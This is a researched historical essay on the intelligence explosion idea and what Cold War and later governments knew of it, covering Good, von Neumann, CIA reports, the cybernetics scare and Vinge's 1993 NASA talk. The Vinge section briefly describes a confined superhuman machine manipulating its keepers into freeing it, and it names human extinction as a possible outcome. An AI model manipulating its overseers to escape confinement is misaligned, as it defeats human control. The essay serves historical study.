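# What governments, militaries and companies have known about a possible intelligence explosion, and how they have responded

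## What is an intelligence explosion, and what counts as knowing about it?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence. A machine that is better than people at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. The British mathematician I. J. Good, a former government codebreaker, named the idea and gave it its standard form in the 1960s. The process that would drive the explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Its supposed result is superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every domain.

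For a long time, the idea of an intelligence explosion was discussed mainly by mathematicians, philosophers and science fiction writers. By September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had called for urgent preparation "at the highest levels of government leadership". It is hard to establish whether people at those levels already knew of the possibility, and since when, because several different ideas share the word "singularity", and an official can hear of an idea without judging it or acting on it.

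### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He left implicit that the process has to repeat, which Ord (2026) spells out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each must be better than the last at AI research as well as at everything else.

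Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His argument requires docility for this benefit, but not for the explosion itself. Ord, like many writers, ends his quotation of the passage before this clause, so readers who know Good only second-hand may well have learned about the loop without the warning.

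Good wrote in his opening sentence that human survival depends on building the machine early. He guessed that it would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the value that an earlier estimate had put on the economist J. M. Keynes, though he conceded that its value could be negative and that the human race might become redundant. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

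Good found it curious that so few people outside science fiction made the point. As an example, he cited B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer, who said on television in August 1962 that it was not worth building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that if a machine of ordinary intellect were possible, one costing perhaps twice as much might be ultraintelligent. He took Bowden's remark as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook the explosion. It is weaker evidence than that, since Bowden may have heard the argument and thought little of it. But it does show that we can't assume people who talk about human-level machines, or what is now called artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks), have an intelligence explosion in mind.

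### The step in dispute

Some critics doubt that general intelligence is a coherent notion, and others doubt that machines will reach the human level soon. Most criticism in the recent technical literature targets the assumption that each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is coherent and that machines will reach the human level soon, and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. Research, he argues, resembles fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept chips improving on schedule only by using far more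 labour and capital.

In those fields, however, the researchers were human, and a better drug did not add to their number. Ord sets out the difference with an equation that much of this literature borrows from the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the level of AI technology and L the research labour applied to it:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of a researcher, λ (at most 1) allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, and β (above 0) allows for ideas becoming harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate declines. If AI does all the research, the supply of labour, L, is the stock of computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A. Substituting L = C·A into the equation changes the exponent on A to 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, the exponent exceeds 1 and progress accelerates with no extra people or chips.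 If β is larger, progress slows. Good's argument therefore allows ideas to become harder to find, but it requires each gain to add research power faster than the difficulty grows.

Attempts to measure this balance have put it close to the break-even point. Chan and colleagues express it as the returns to research effort, r, where 1 is break-even, and cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. They caution that the data are limited and the models simplified. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine whether the acceleration is already self-sustaining. By their calibration, it would be if each one-point rise in a standard index of AI capability raised research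 productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the gain per point since the launch of coding agents has been 9%, and that it is rising.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two requirements that the simpler equation combines. AI systems must take over a growing share of research tasks, and they must also do more work per unit of computing power on the tasks they already have. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only the share of tasks grows, a fixed stock of computers must cover more and more of them. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 on the share of tasks and 1.07 on efficiency, with wide intervals around both and 1 again as the threshold. An explosion follows in 49% of his simulations. This is compatible with the 9% figure, which describes the feedback as it stands, whereas Tadepalli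 works out where recent trends would eventually lead. But the studies share a family of models and some of their data, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments, and a shortage of it might be enough to stop the loop. Whitfill and Wu argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. If it substitutes poorly, software alone can produce an explosion only if a fixed number of human researchers could have produced one too.

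Researchers also use the word "explosion" for stronger and weaker claims. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues mean that years of advances arrive in months or less. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. He also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Reaching it would require the time taken by each cycle of the loop to shrink towards zero. A minister could therefore reject the infinite version and accept the version in months without contradiction. A minister could also know all this and still think an explosion unlikely, so disbelief doesn't show that a minister is uninformed.

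### Two other things called the singularity

A technological singularity, in the broad sense, is a point past which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, makes human affairs unpredictable or unrecognisable. Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the dangers of AI, observed that discussions of the singularity seemed to be splitting into three schools of thought, one of which was the intelligence explosion. Two related ideas come up often enough in official settings to cause confusion.

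The common claim that the mathematician John von Neumann foresaw an intelligence explosion has thin support. It rests on a single sentence in Ulam's obituary of him, *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence doesn't mention machines that design machines. Ulam also didn't make clear which of them used the word "singularity", although later writers, among them Vernor Vinge in *Technological Singularity* (1993), credit von Neumann with it. When Ulam sent a first draft of the obituary to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957, he described it as "written in haste".

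Von Neumann is a good example of an official who thought about accelerating change. President Eisenhower named him to the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1954, and he chaired a committee on intercontinental missiles. In his 1955 essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, he attributed the danger to geography and politics, because industrial technology had always had more room to spread into and that room was running out. He called progress in control and communication "explosive", but he meant the sum of improvements across a whole field, and the crisis he described was a collision between technology and the political units of the day.

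The other neighbouring idea comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolates from growth trends. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he says the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the current rate. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, says he expects the singularity in 2045, when people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Kurzweil also describes a feedback loop, but a different one, driven by the whole of civilisation. In his mathematical appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the speed of computing is proportional to the world's knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the speed of computing. The basic model produces ordinary exponential growth, which never reaches a singularity in the mathematical sense.

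Someone can extrapolate trends in computing without predicting an intelligence explosion, or the reverse. A procurement officer who extends a chart of computing speed to 2045 to decide what processors a radar will need is using Kurzweil's method, but he needn't believe anything about machines that redesign themselves. Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, on the other hand, put their names to the paper by Chan and colleagues, which describes an intelligence explosion as a break with the largely steady progress of recent years, whereas Kurzweil's whole case rests on the steady curve. Thorstad cautions anyone who relies on such curves that a well-known 1960 model extrapolated the growth of world population and reached infinity in 2026.

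### Degrees of awareness and kinds of response

Elites are people who can use their office, command or capital to direct the resources of a state, an armed force or a large company. Their official advisers also count as elites. Elites' awareness comes in three degrees.

- Exposed: the idea reached the institution, for instance in a letter, a briefing or testimony.
- Assessed: the institution judged the idea in writing, whatever the verdict.
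- Acted: money, rules or orders followed.

Exposure is a low bar. If the singularity sentence was already in the draft that Ulam mailed to Oppenheimer, then the Institute for Advanced Study, which Oppenheimer directed, was exposed, but only to the idea of accelerating change. Assessment requires a document in which somebody weighs the possibility on the institution's behalf, even if they conclude that it is fantasy. Action must be linked to the idea, so a government that funds AI research to increase exports has not acted on the intelligence explosion, however much it spends. The degrees need not come in order, since an institution that fears a rival may spend first and assess later.

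Elites then respond in five broad ways: ignoring the possibility, setting it aside as remote, racing to be first, managing the risk, or opposing development. Setting the possibility aside involves a judgement about it, while ignoring it leaves none on record. Opposing means opposing the technology, as a legislator does by seeking a ban on building superintelligence. A legislator who angrily dismisses the idea as a billionaires' fairy tale has set it aside. Demands for a pause until safeguards exist fall between managing and opposing, and the terms of each demand determine which is closer.

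A government that believes in a possible intelligence explosion could race to develop AI, seek an agreement with its rivals, or do both in the same year. In a 2011 analysis of arms races, Shulman and Armstrong reasoned that a state with a lead of only a few months might use an explosion to put its rivals many technological generations behind, which gives states a strong motive to race. The same possibility gives every state a stronger reason to seek an agreement than nuclear weapons did, because an accident during development could destroy all of them. But such an agreement would be harder to verify than one on nuclear weapons, since AI research needs no rare radioactive materials.

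### Rules of evidence

Most of the surviving evidence is ambiguous, so a few rules are needed to avoid reading too much into it. Staff colleges require their students to write, and a thesis on the singularity shows only what one officer thought and one supervisor passed. It becomes evidence about the armed force once a manual, a budget or an order adopts its ideas. Similarly, sponsoring a conference does not mean endorsing the views presented there. This applies to whoever paid for the 1962 conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles, which included a talk that Good partly based his paper on.

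A consultant's private opinion is also not that of his employer. In his paper, Good thanks Mrs. Euthie Anthony of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which did research for the Pentagon, for the "arduous task" of typing it. So at least one person at a defence institute handled the text before it was published, but this does not show that anyone in authority there read it or agreed with it.

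Keyword searches need the most care. A match may be about something else, since "singularity" is an everyday term in mathematics and physics, and a search for "explosive" progress would find von Neumann's essay of 1955. A list of twenty hits also doesn't show how rare mentions are unless we know whether the search covered two thousand documents or two million. A lack of hits is no more reliable, because an official can describe the loop without using any of the usual words, and some of the relevant files may still be secret.

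## What did Cold War governments and their advisers know?

The documents that have come to light show that Cold War officials read and wrote about machines that think, learn or run factories, but hardly ever about a machine that designs a better machine. By the mid-1960s American intelligence officers were writing reports on artificial intelligence, and a warning about "self-teaching computers" had reached the Kennedy White House. These documents don't establish that officials knew about the idea of an intelligence explosion, although John von Neumann and I. J. Good, whom later writers most often credit with it, both worked for governments.

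### The authors' official posts

Von Neumann had by far the better access. He sat on the Atomic Energy Commission, chaired the missile committee, and advised the CIA and the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which studied new weapons for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. His technical work also came closer to Good's loop than the conversation Ulam remembered. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, he argued that automata above a critical level of complexity could build automata more complex than themselves, and that this process could become explosive. His subject was not intelligence but self-reproduction and how living things can evolve greater complexity. The lectures appeared in print only in 1966, nine years after his death, and he left the point out of the essay on technology he wrote for the general public while in office.

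Good worked out the whole argument for an intelligence explosion but held less senior posts. His curriculum vitae (Good, 2004) lists wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, eleven years at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British signals intelligence agency, and three years at the Admiralty Research Laboratory from 1959. He also sat on official committees on communication theory, on signals and data handling, and on communications.

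Good had described the explosion six years before his famous paper, in a lecture at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights on 2 June 1959. The title page of Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, gives his affiliation as the Royal Naval Scientific Service. He argued that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to designing a better one, and "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

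By 1959, Good, a British government scientist, had described both the self-improvement loop and its danger in a lecture at IBM, so people at the company had heard the idea. The evidence that the British government knew of it is weaker, because a lecture abroad by an employee does not amount to a briefing, and it is unknown whether Good raised the explosion on any of his committees. He did not think he had much influence. According to a biography from the University of St Andrews, he said in the early 1950s that his work at GCHQ was pointless but harmless.

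The 1965 paper's acknowledgements include a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which may point to a broader connection. IDA was a nonprofit that took over the work of the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group in 1956. It also served the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), and by 1964 twelve universities oversaw it, according to INFORMS's *Institute for Defense Analyses*. IDA's timeline records that it established a Communications Research Division in Princeton at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. The division opened in 1959 to apply mathematics to cryptology, according to IDA's *Wayne Raskind, Begins role as Director of CCR-P*.

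Good was a consultant to this division from 1962 to 1964, throughout his work on the paper. He gave the first of the talks behind it in October 1962, finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964. The most likely explanation for the note is that Good, as a consultant, had his typing done at the office. The building that IDA occupied from 1960 is named after von Neumann, as the Princetoniana Museum's *Von Neumann Hall* records.

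IDA, an NSA contractor, employed Good while he wrote the standard statement of the intelligence explosion. IDA was therefore exposed to the idea, but only barely. Good thanks Mrs. Anthony in a footnote on the first page, below his claim that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines, so anyone who glanced at that page would have seen the idea. But he doesn't mention anyone commissioning or reviewing the paper. IDA's president at the time was Richard Bissell, previously the CIA's Deputy Director for Plans, and no evidence connects him with the paper.

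The NSA was reading about machines that learn. Ptak (2011) reproduces part of the reading list from an NSA report of about 1964 on the need for thinking machines. The list includes two papers in which R. M. Friedberg and colleagues at IBM tried to make a computer improve its own programs by trial and error. This was self-improvement on a very small scale, far from a machine that could do the researchers' own work.

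### The cybernetics scare

Worry about intelligent machinery is known to have reached the president only once in this period, and it concerned the Soviet economy. Cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed in 1948, treats animals, machines and societies as systems that steer themselves by feedback. The Soviet press at first denounced it as a reactionary pseudo-science, but military computer specialists rehabilitated it after Stalin's death. In October 1961 a new Communist Party programme named it among the sciences that would build communism. The boldest advocates of cybernetics wanted to link regional computer centres into a national network that would plan the whole economy.

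In *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), the historian Slava Gerovitch uses archives to trace Washington's reaction to Soviet cybernetics. Senior CIA researchers warned in August 1961 that Moscow was prepared to use cybernetic methods for "the shaping of society as a whole". The CIA formed a task force under the analyst John J. Ford. On 15 October 1962 Ford was briefing Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the home of the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, when news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him.

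Two days later Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a historian and special assistant to President Kennedy. Ford wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had taken no official position on Soviet cybernetics. On 20 October, during the missile crisis, Schlesinger passed the warning to Robert Kennedy. He wrote that the "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give Moscow a tremendous advantage. By 1970, he warned, the Soviet Union might be using "self-teaching computers" to run whole complexes of industries by feedback control, and "we are finished" if America went on neglecting the field.

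Schlesinger's self-teaching computers would learn to run factories, and the danger he saw was a rival with a more productive economy. The phrase resembles Good's language, but Schlesinger's warning doesn't depend on computers becoming cleverer than people or designing their successors.

Schlesinger raised the matter with the president in November. On 28 November Kennedy dictated a memorandum saying that his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, should have a panel compare American with Soviet efforts and work out "what this means for the future". The panel, chaired by the biophysicist Walter Rosenblith, met several times in 1963. Its members included the mathematician John Tukey, the computer scientist Willis Ware and the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had already given his opinion in a letter of 1 November 1962 to Walter Heller, the president's chief economic adviser. He judged Soviet mathematical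 planning to be no more than the sum of what American corporations already did in operations research. He wrote that the Soviets were collecting large amounts of economic data that nobody knew how to use, and that computers might serve merely as "a mystical symbol of accuracy".

Wiesner himself thought the idea of a cybernetics gap "ridiculous in the extreme". The AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who also took part in the panel's work, recalled in his 1991 memoirs that they had reported the CIA's document to be "a fairy story". Simon was writing with hindsight, but Arrow's letter shows that the doubts existed from the start. The panel ended when Kennedy was assassinated and Wiesner resigned.

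The sceptics were right about Soviet practice. The Moscow institute meant to develop the planning network opened in 1963 without a building or a computer. In 1967 it received its first computer, which was slow and unreliable, and installed it in a local high school. Its first network linked two computers. When Wiesner toured the Soviet Union in 1964 to see the results of what he called the "cybernetics binge", the only modern automated plant he could find bottled champagne. The obstacles were political as much as technical. Gerovitch explains in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015) that the industrial ministries would not share information or authority, so in the 1970s each built its own system, incompatible with the others.

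Alarm about Soviet cybernetics faded in the White House sooner than in the agencies. In February 1964 the CIA sent a secret report on the subject to a hundred people in the Pentagon, the State Department, the NSA and elsewhere. An Air Force commander, Colonel Raymond Sleeper, later warned that a "cybernated" system might be imposed on Americans from a command centre in Moscow. The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) reported more than 100 new Soviet computer centres in a single year and described a marked acceleration, though it said the planned national network was still at an early stage.

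American officials took cybernetic planning seriously enough to have a presidential panel assess it, but the assessment did not cover an intelligence explosion. The scare may have made the broader subject harder to raise. Gerovitch quotes the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster, who remembered that officials wanted to "chase out cybernetics as fast as they could" once it had become associated with communism.

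### The CIA on artificial intelligence

The CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence turned to AI itself in a report dated 8 September 1964, *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*. According to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified files, the report became public only in April 2018, in response to a request filed in November 2016. Given that delay, other documents like it may still be unreleased.

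The CIA (1964), working chiefly from open Soviet literature, concluded that Soviet research was about as advanced as American research and would progress at least as fast. It considered significant theoretical achievements within five years "highly probable". But it judged that the Soviets were two to three years behind in self-organising systems as of 1961, and that work on machines that plan was at a very early stage in both countries.

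They also reported a debate on whether machines could surpass people in intellectual activity, particularly creative work. It took place in Moscow in June 1962, at a meeting of about 1,000 specialists on the philosophical problems of cybernetics. The neurophysiologist P. K. Anokhin said machines could not, because they solve only the problems people assign to them, by methods people put into them. V. M. Glushkov, who directed the cybernetics institute in Kiev, answered that some machines already posed and solved subsidiary problems of their own. He thought a machine could be smarter than one man or even a group of men, but never smarter than human society as a whole, because people had created machines for their use and not the reverse.

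Good's argument removes Glushkov's limit. If machines take over designing machines, society is no longer guaranteed to stay ahead just because people built the first one. Nobody in the CIA's account of the conference makes this point.

An American intelligence agency recorded in 1964 that leading Soviet scientists thought superhuman machines both possible and necessary. Some argued that the brain, a product of slow evolution, had reached certain limits of memory and speed, so a perfect copy would do no better at the tasks then facing the state. The agency's analysts summarised the conclusion as being that people would have to build machine "brains" that surpassed their own if they were to solve ever more complex problems. M. V. Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, similarly argued that engineers should copy nature creatively rather than literally.

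The report also uses the term "self-improvement", but in a modest sense, to explain "self-organization", a capability that engineers at the Moscow Power Engineering Institute had built into a learning machine modelled on conditioned reflexes. It describes no machine that designs a better machine. The experiments of M. A. Ayzerman, whom the analysts ranked with his Western counterparts, show how modest machine learning was then. After training on 10 handwritten samples of each of five digits, his program recognised all the test samples. With ten digits, its success rate fell to 85%.

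The CIA's report assessed how far a rival had got towards machines that think. It also passed on the idea of machines that surpass people, but did not assess it. Its preface called AI a "far out" field whose potential could be "only dimly seen and not evaluated at present". The only consequence the analysts spelled out was that AI would strengthen a centralised state such as the Soviet one if it greatly improved decisions about the economy or national strategy.

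Clotworthy's *Some Far-Out Thoughts on Computers*, a more playful piece published in the CIA's in-house journal about 1962, proposed a daily "political weather map" of unstable governments and an electronic stand-in for the mind of a foreign leader such as Mao. He would not bet against such a stand-in existing by 2000. He inferred from von Neumann's unfinished last book that computers and brains might not differ in kind, and that science would inevitably narrow the differences in degree. He did not ask what would happen after the gap closed. He imagined computers doing routine calculation so that officers could give more attention to problems of judgement.

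### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Public debate about control had already begun. In May 1960 Norbert Wiener published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in the journal *Science*. He argued that machines can go beyond what their makers put into them, citing a draughts program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that had learned from experience until it could beat Samuel. Because a learning machine may act too fast for people to intervene, Wiener wrote, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they have given it is the one they really want. He warned that a machine that learned strategy from war games whose scoring did not match the country's real interests might win on points and sacrifice national survival.

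Samuel replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are those of its programmer or follow from rules the programmer laid down. He granted that programs might modify their own rules, and even that one machine might design and build a more capable one. But he argued that it would do so only after people had told it how to proceed.

Samuel's concession matters more here than his rebuttal. By the autumn of 1960, he had described the first step of Good's loop in a journal that every scientific adviser in Washington could be expected to see, and he thought it harmless. His reply also does not really answer Wiener's objection, which is that a machine's makers can fail to foresee what their instructions imply, even when the machine follows them exactly.

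Wiesner, the president's science adviser, regarded Wiener as his mentor, so the warning could have reached him, but their relationship doesn't show that it did. Wiener had turned against military research after Hiroshima, and Gerovitch notes that the FBI watched him closely and that his ideas came under suspicion too. When Wiesner convened a panel on cybernetics three years after the warning, its brief was to compare the United States with the Soviet Union.

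### Dates for machines that think

A study group on the Air Force's future research estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem-solving of military significance. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported this in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), an article better known for its vision of people and computers working in partnership. He calculated that the estimate left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he allowed that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future.

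In 1962 Licklider became head of ARPA's new office for information processing, which soon paid for much of American AI research. Marvin Minsky of MIT remembered the funding as "heaven", with more money than his group could spend. Licklider expected machines to overtake people eventually, but the spending is poor evidence that he acted on that belief. He argued to the Pentagon that commanders needed to interact with computers directly instead of waiting for batches of results, and he valued the years before machines could manage alone as the most creative that people would ever have.

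RAND, the think tank that the Air Force had founded, surveyed experts more systematically. For their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise or defend their estimates. This is meant to keep the most senior or talkative members from swaying the rest. The 82 respondents were divided among six panels, on subjects from population to weapons, and answered four rounds of questionnaires. The automation panel estimated when a machine would be able to understand a standard IQ test and score above 150, and its median answer was 1990.

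The forecast measures a machine's intelligence by an IQ score that few people could reach. IQ tests don't measure the ability to design a computer, so the forecast leaves open whether such a machine could do research. Gordon and Helmer also issued the study as a RAND paper, a series that gave the authors' views rather than those of RAND or its government sponsors. The study therefore shows that people close to the Air Force had considered such machines, but it is not an assessment by the Air Force.

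Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had left RAND to found the Hudson Institute, forecast the future of computers by extending a growth curve. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony J. Wiener observed that computer performance had been rising tenfold every two or three years. If that continued to the end of the century, performance would increase by a factor of between a hundred billion and ten quadrillion, and people would have to reconsider everything they believed about the limits of computers. Kahn and Wiener thought it likely that by 2000 computers would match or surpass some of the most human intellectual abilities, perhaps including creative ones. If computers turned out to be unable to do so, they wrote, that would be one of the century's most important discoveries. Yet they placed "true" artificial intelligence among the possibilities they considered less likely but important.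 Their method was later associated with Kurzweil. In their forecast, computers do not speed up the growth by designing their successors.

The forecast dates of 1980, 1990 and 2000 are close to the guess of Good, who thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built before the century ended. Officials and their advisers could therefore expect machines to equal people within a working lifetime without concluding, as Good did, that an intelligence explosion would follow. A belief in slow progress can't explain why they missed this step in the argument.

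### Jobs and automation

Governments did act on a different fear, that machines would take people's jobs. In February 1962 President Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the decade was to keep full employment while automation was replacing men. The following month he signed the Manpower Development and Training Act, which paid for retraining.

In March 1964 a committee whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memorandum, "The Triple Revolution", about changes in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", its term for the joining of computers to self-regulating machines. The committee argued that cybernation would give the economy almost unlimited productive capacity while requiring less and less human labour. Wages could then no longer distribute the wealth, so the government should guarantee everyone an income as a right.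 Good had imagined the same end of work in his 1959 lecture, but he thought it would come from machines that design machines, while the committee thought more of the automation that factories were already installing would be enough.

In August 1964 Johnson signed a law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Kennedy had proposed a commission on automation the year before, so the idea did not come from the memorandum. The commission's members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas J. Watson Jr., the head of IBM. Good had described the intelligence explosion at IBM's research centre in 1959.

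The commission published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. It blamed unemployment mainly on weak demand and held that technology eliminates particular jobs rather than work in general. It still recommended public jobs for people who could not find work and a minimum income for families. The commission concluded that technical progress had sped up in recent decades and might do so again, but that a sharp break in its continuity had not occurred and was unlikely in the next ten years.

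That official assessment of accelerating technology was based largely on statistics on output per hour of work. Economists could use these to determine whether existing machines were transforming the economy, but not whether a machine yet to be built would design a better one.

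## How did the singularity enter official papers between 1993 and 2012?

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, presented Good's argument to government engineers at a NASA symposium in Ohio. Over the next two decades the idea reached American officials mainly as a minor part of discussions about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Congress mentioned superhuman AI in a 2003 law, and in 2007 a congressional economist listed "The Singularity" as a possible stage of nanotechnology.

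### Vinge's keynote at NASA

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, much as Kahn and Wiener had done in 1967. From Good he took the idea that once a greater intelligence drove progress, it would create still greater ones in less and less time.

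Vinge quoted Good's passage, including the condition that the machine be docile, but thought Good had not drawn the most disturbing conclusion. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be a tool for people, any more than people are tools for rabbits. He named human extinction as one possible outcome.

He also thought governments could do very little. Even if every government understood the threat and feared it, he argued, progress would continue, because the economic and military advantages of automation were so great that a ban would only let somebody else get there first. He had no more faith in technical safeguards. A machine confined by people who thought a million times more slowly than it did would eventually give them some "helpful advice" that set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the dangerous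 version. This last argument assumes that rivals could not agree on the same rules and check that everyone keeps them.

Vinge acknowledged that the singularity might never come. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants expected computers to match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, which could leave the computers of the day ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. If they were right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s and no runaway would follow.

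Vinge suggested more work on combining people with computers, for example in chess teams and over the internet, though he did not ask for less AI research. He had hoped that combining the two would be a safer path, but by the end of the paper he was no longer sure.

His hosts were Vision-21, a group of volunteers at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland who wanted their colleagues to look beyond the technologies they had already mastered. The group's stated purpose was to stimulate thinking about the science needed to explore and develop space over the next thousand years. The proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), include notes on the audience's response. In Vinge's discussion session, participants talked about sculptors who design with computers and about who would have access to the internet.

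A session led by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, dealt more directly with machines overtaking people, which he expected between 2030 and 2050. The group asked whether humanity would survive or become "mere pets or mere livestock". Some participants doubted that minds so far beyond ours would keep the competitive instincts that his scenario required. Others wondered whether a collective of such minds might get bogged down like a bureaucracy.

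At the closing panel, the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, raised an old objection by asking how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. Vinge answered that the builders could let programs generate many partial solutions and keep whatever worked. They would not need to understand the result any better than parents understand their children. Arthur Samuel had argued in 1960 that a machine can only do what people have told it how to do, and Vinge's answer is a better reply to that argument than anything Cold War officials are known to have written.

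Carol Stoker, a planetary scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center, then asked the panel whether people really wanted to build machines that would put them out of business in fifty years. Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, replied that the work had momentum and that there was a competition to reach "this place you don't want to go". Stoker interrupted him as he began to say what would happen to those who didn't get there first.

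NASA was exposed to the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1993, when dozens of its staff, including one from headquarters, attended the symposium. The agency published Vinge's paper that December. But nobody at the symposium assessed the idea on NASA's behalf. A session on rocket propulsion ended with a list of suggested next steps, whereas the notes on Vinge's and Moravec's sessions contain none. NASA catalogued the volume under "interdisciplinary science", "cyberspace" and "robotics", so an official searching the subject terms for "artificial intelligence" would have missed it. The paper probably found more readers online, because Vinge let anyone copy and distribute the whole text.

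### Superhuman AI in a nanotechnology law

The engineer Eric Drexler had popularised the idea of molecular machines in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which also discussed superhuman AI. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, treated both as dangers in a widely read April 2000 essay. When governments began to spend heavily on nanotechnology, they also encountered this argument about intelligent machines.

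In 2002 the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored a report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. Its editors, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, expected nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science to merge and greatly benefit people's minds and bodies. In 2004 a European Commission expert group, with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann as its rapporteur, responded more sceptically. It wanted Europe to choose its social goals first and then steer the technologies towards them. The dispute was mostly about how far to alter human beings, which an intelligence explosion doesn't require.

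Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, presented his forecasts to the House Committee on Science on 9 April. He said technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per linear dimension every decade, so most of it would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. By then, he said, computers would have more computing capacity than the human brain, and researchers would be finishing their copy of the brain's design. His written statement included his forecast of 20,000 years of progress in one century.

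In his spoken statement, Kurzweil did not use the word "singularity" or mention machines that design better machines. He discussed the dangers of engineered germs, which he thought the most immediate, and of tiny machines that copy themselves out of control. He said that giving up the research would require a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground. He took some comfort from computer viruses, because defences against them had kept pace without any regulation. That comparison is of little use for superhuman AI, which would be cleverer than the people defending against it, whereas antivirus programmers are at least as clever as virus writers.

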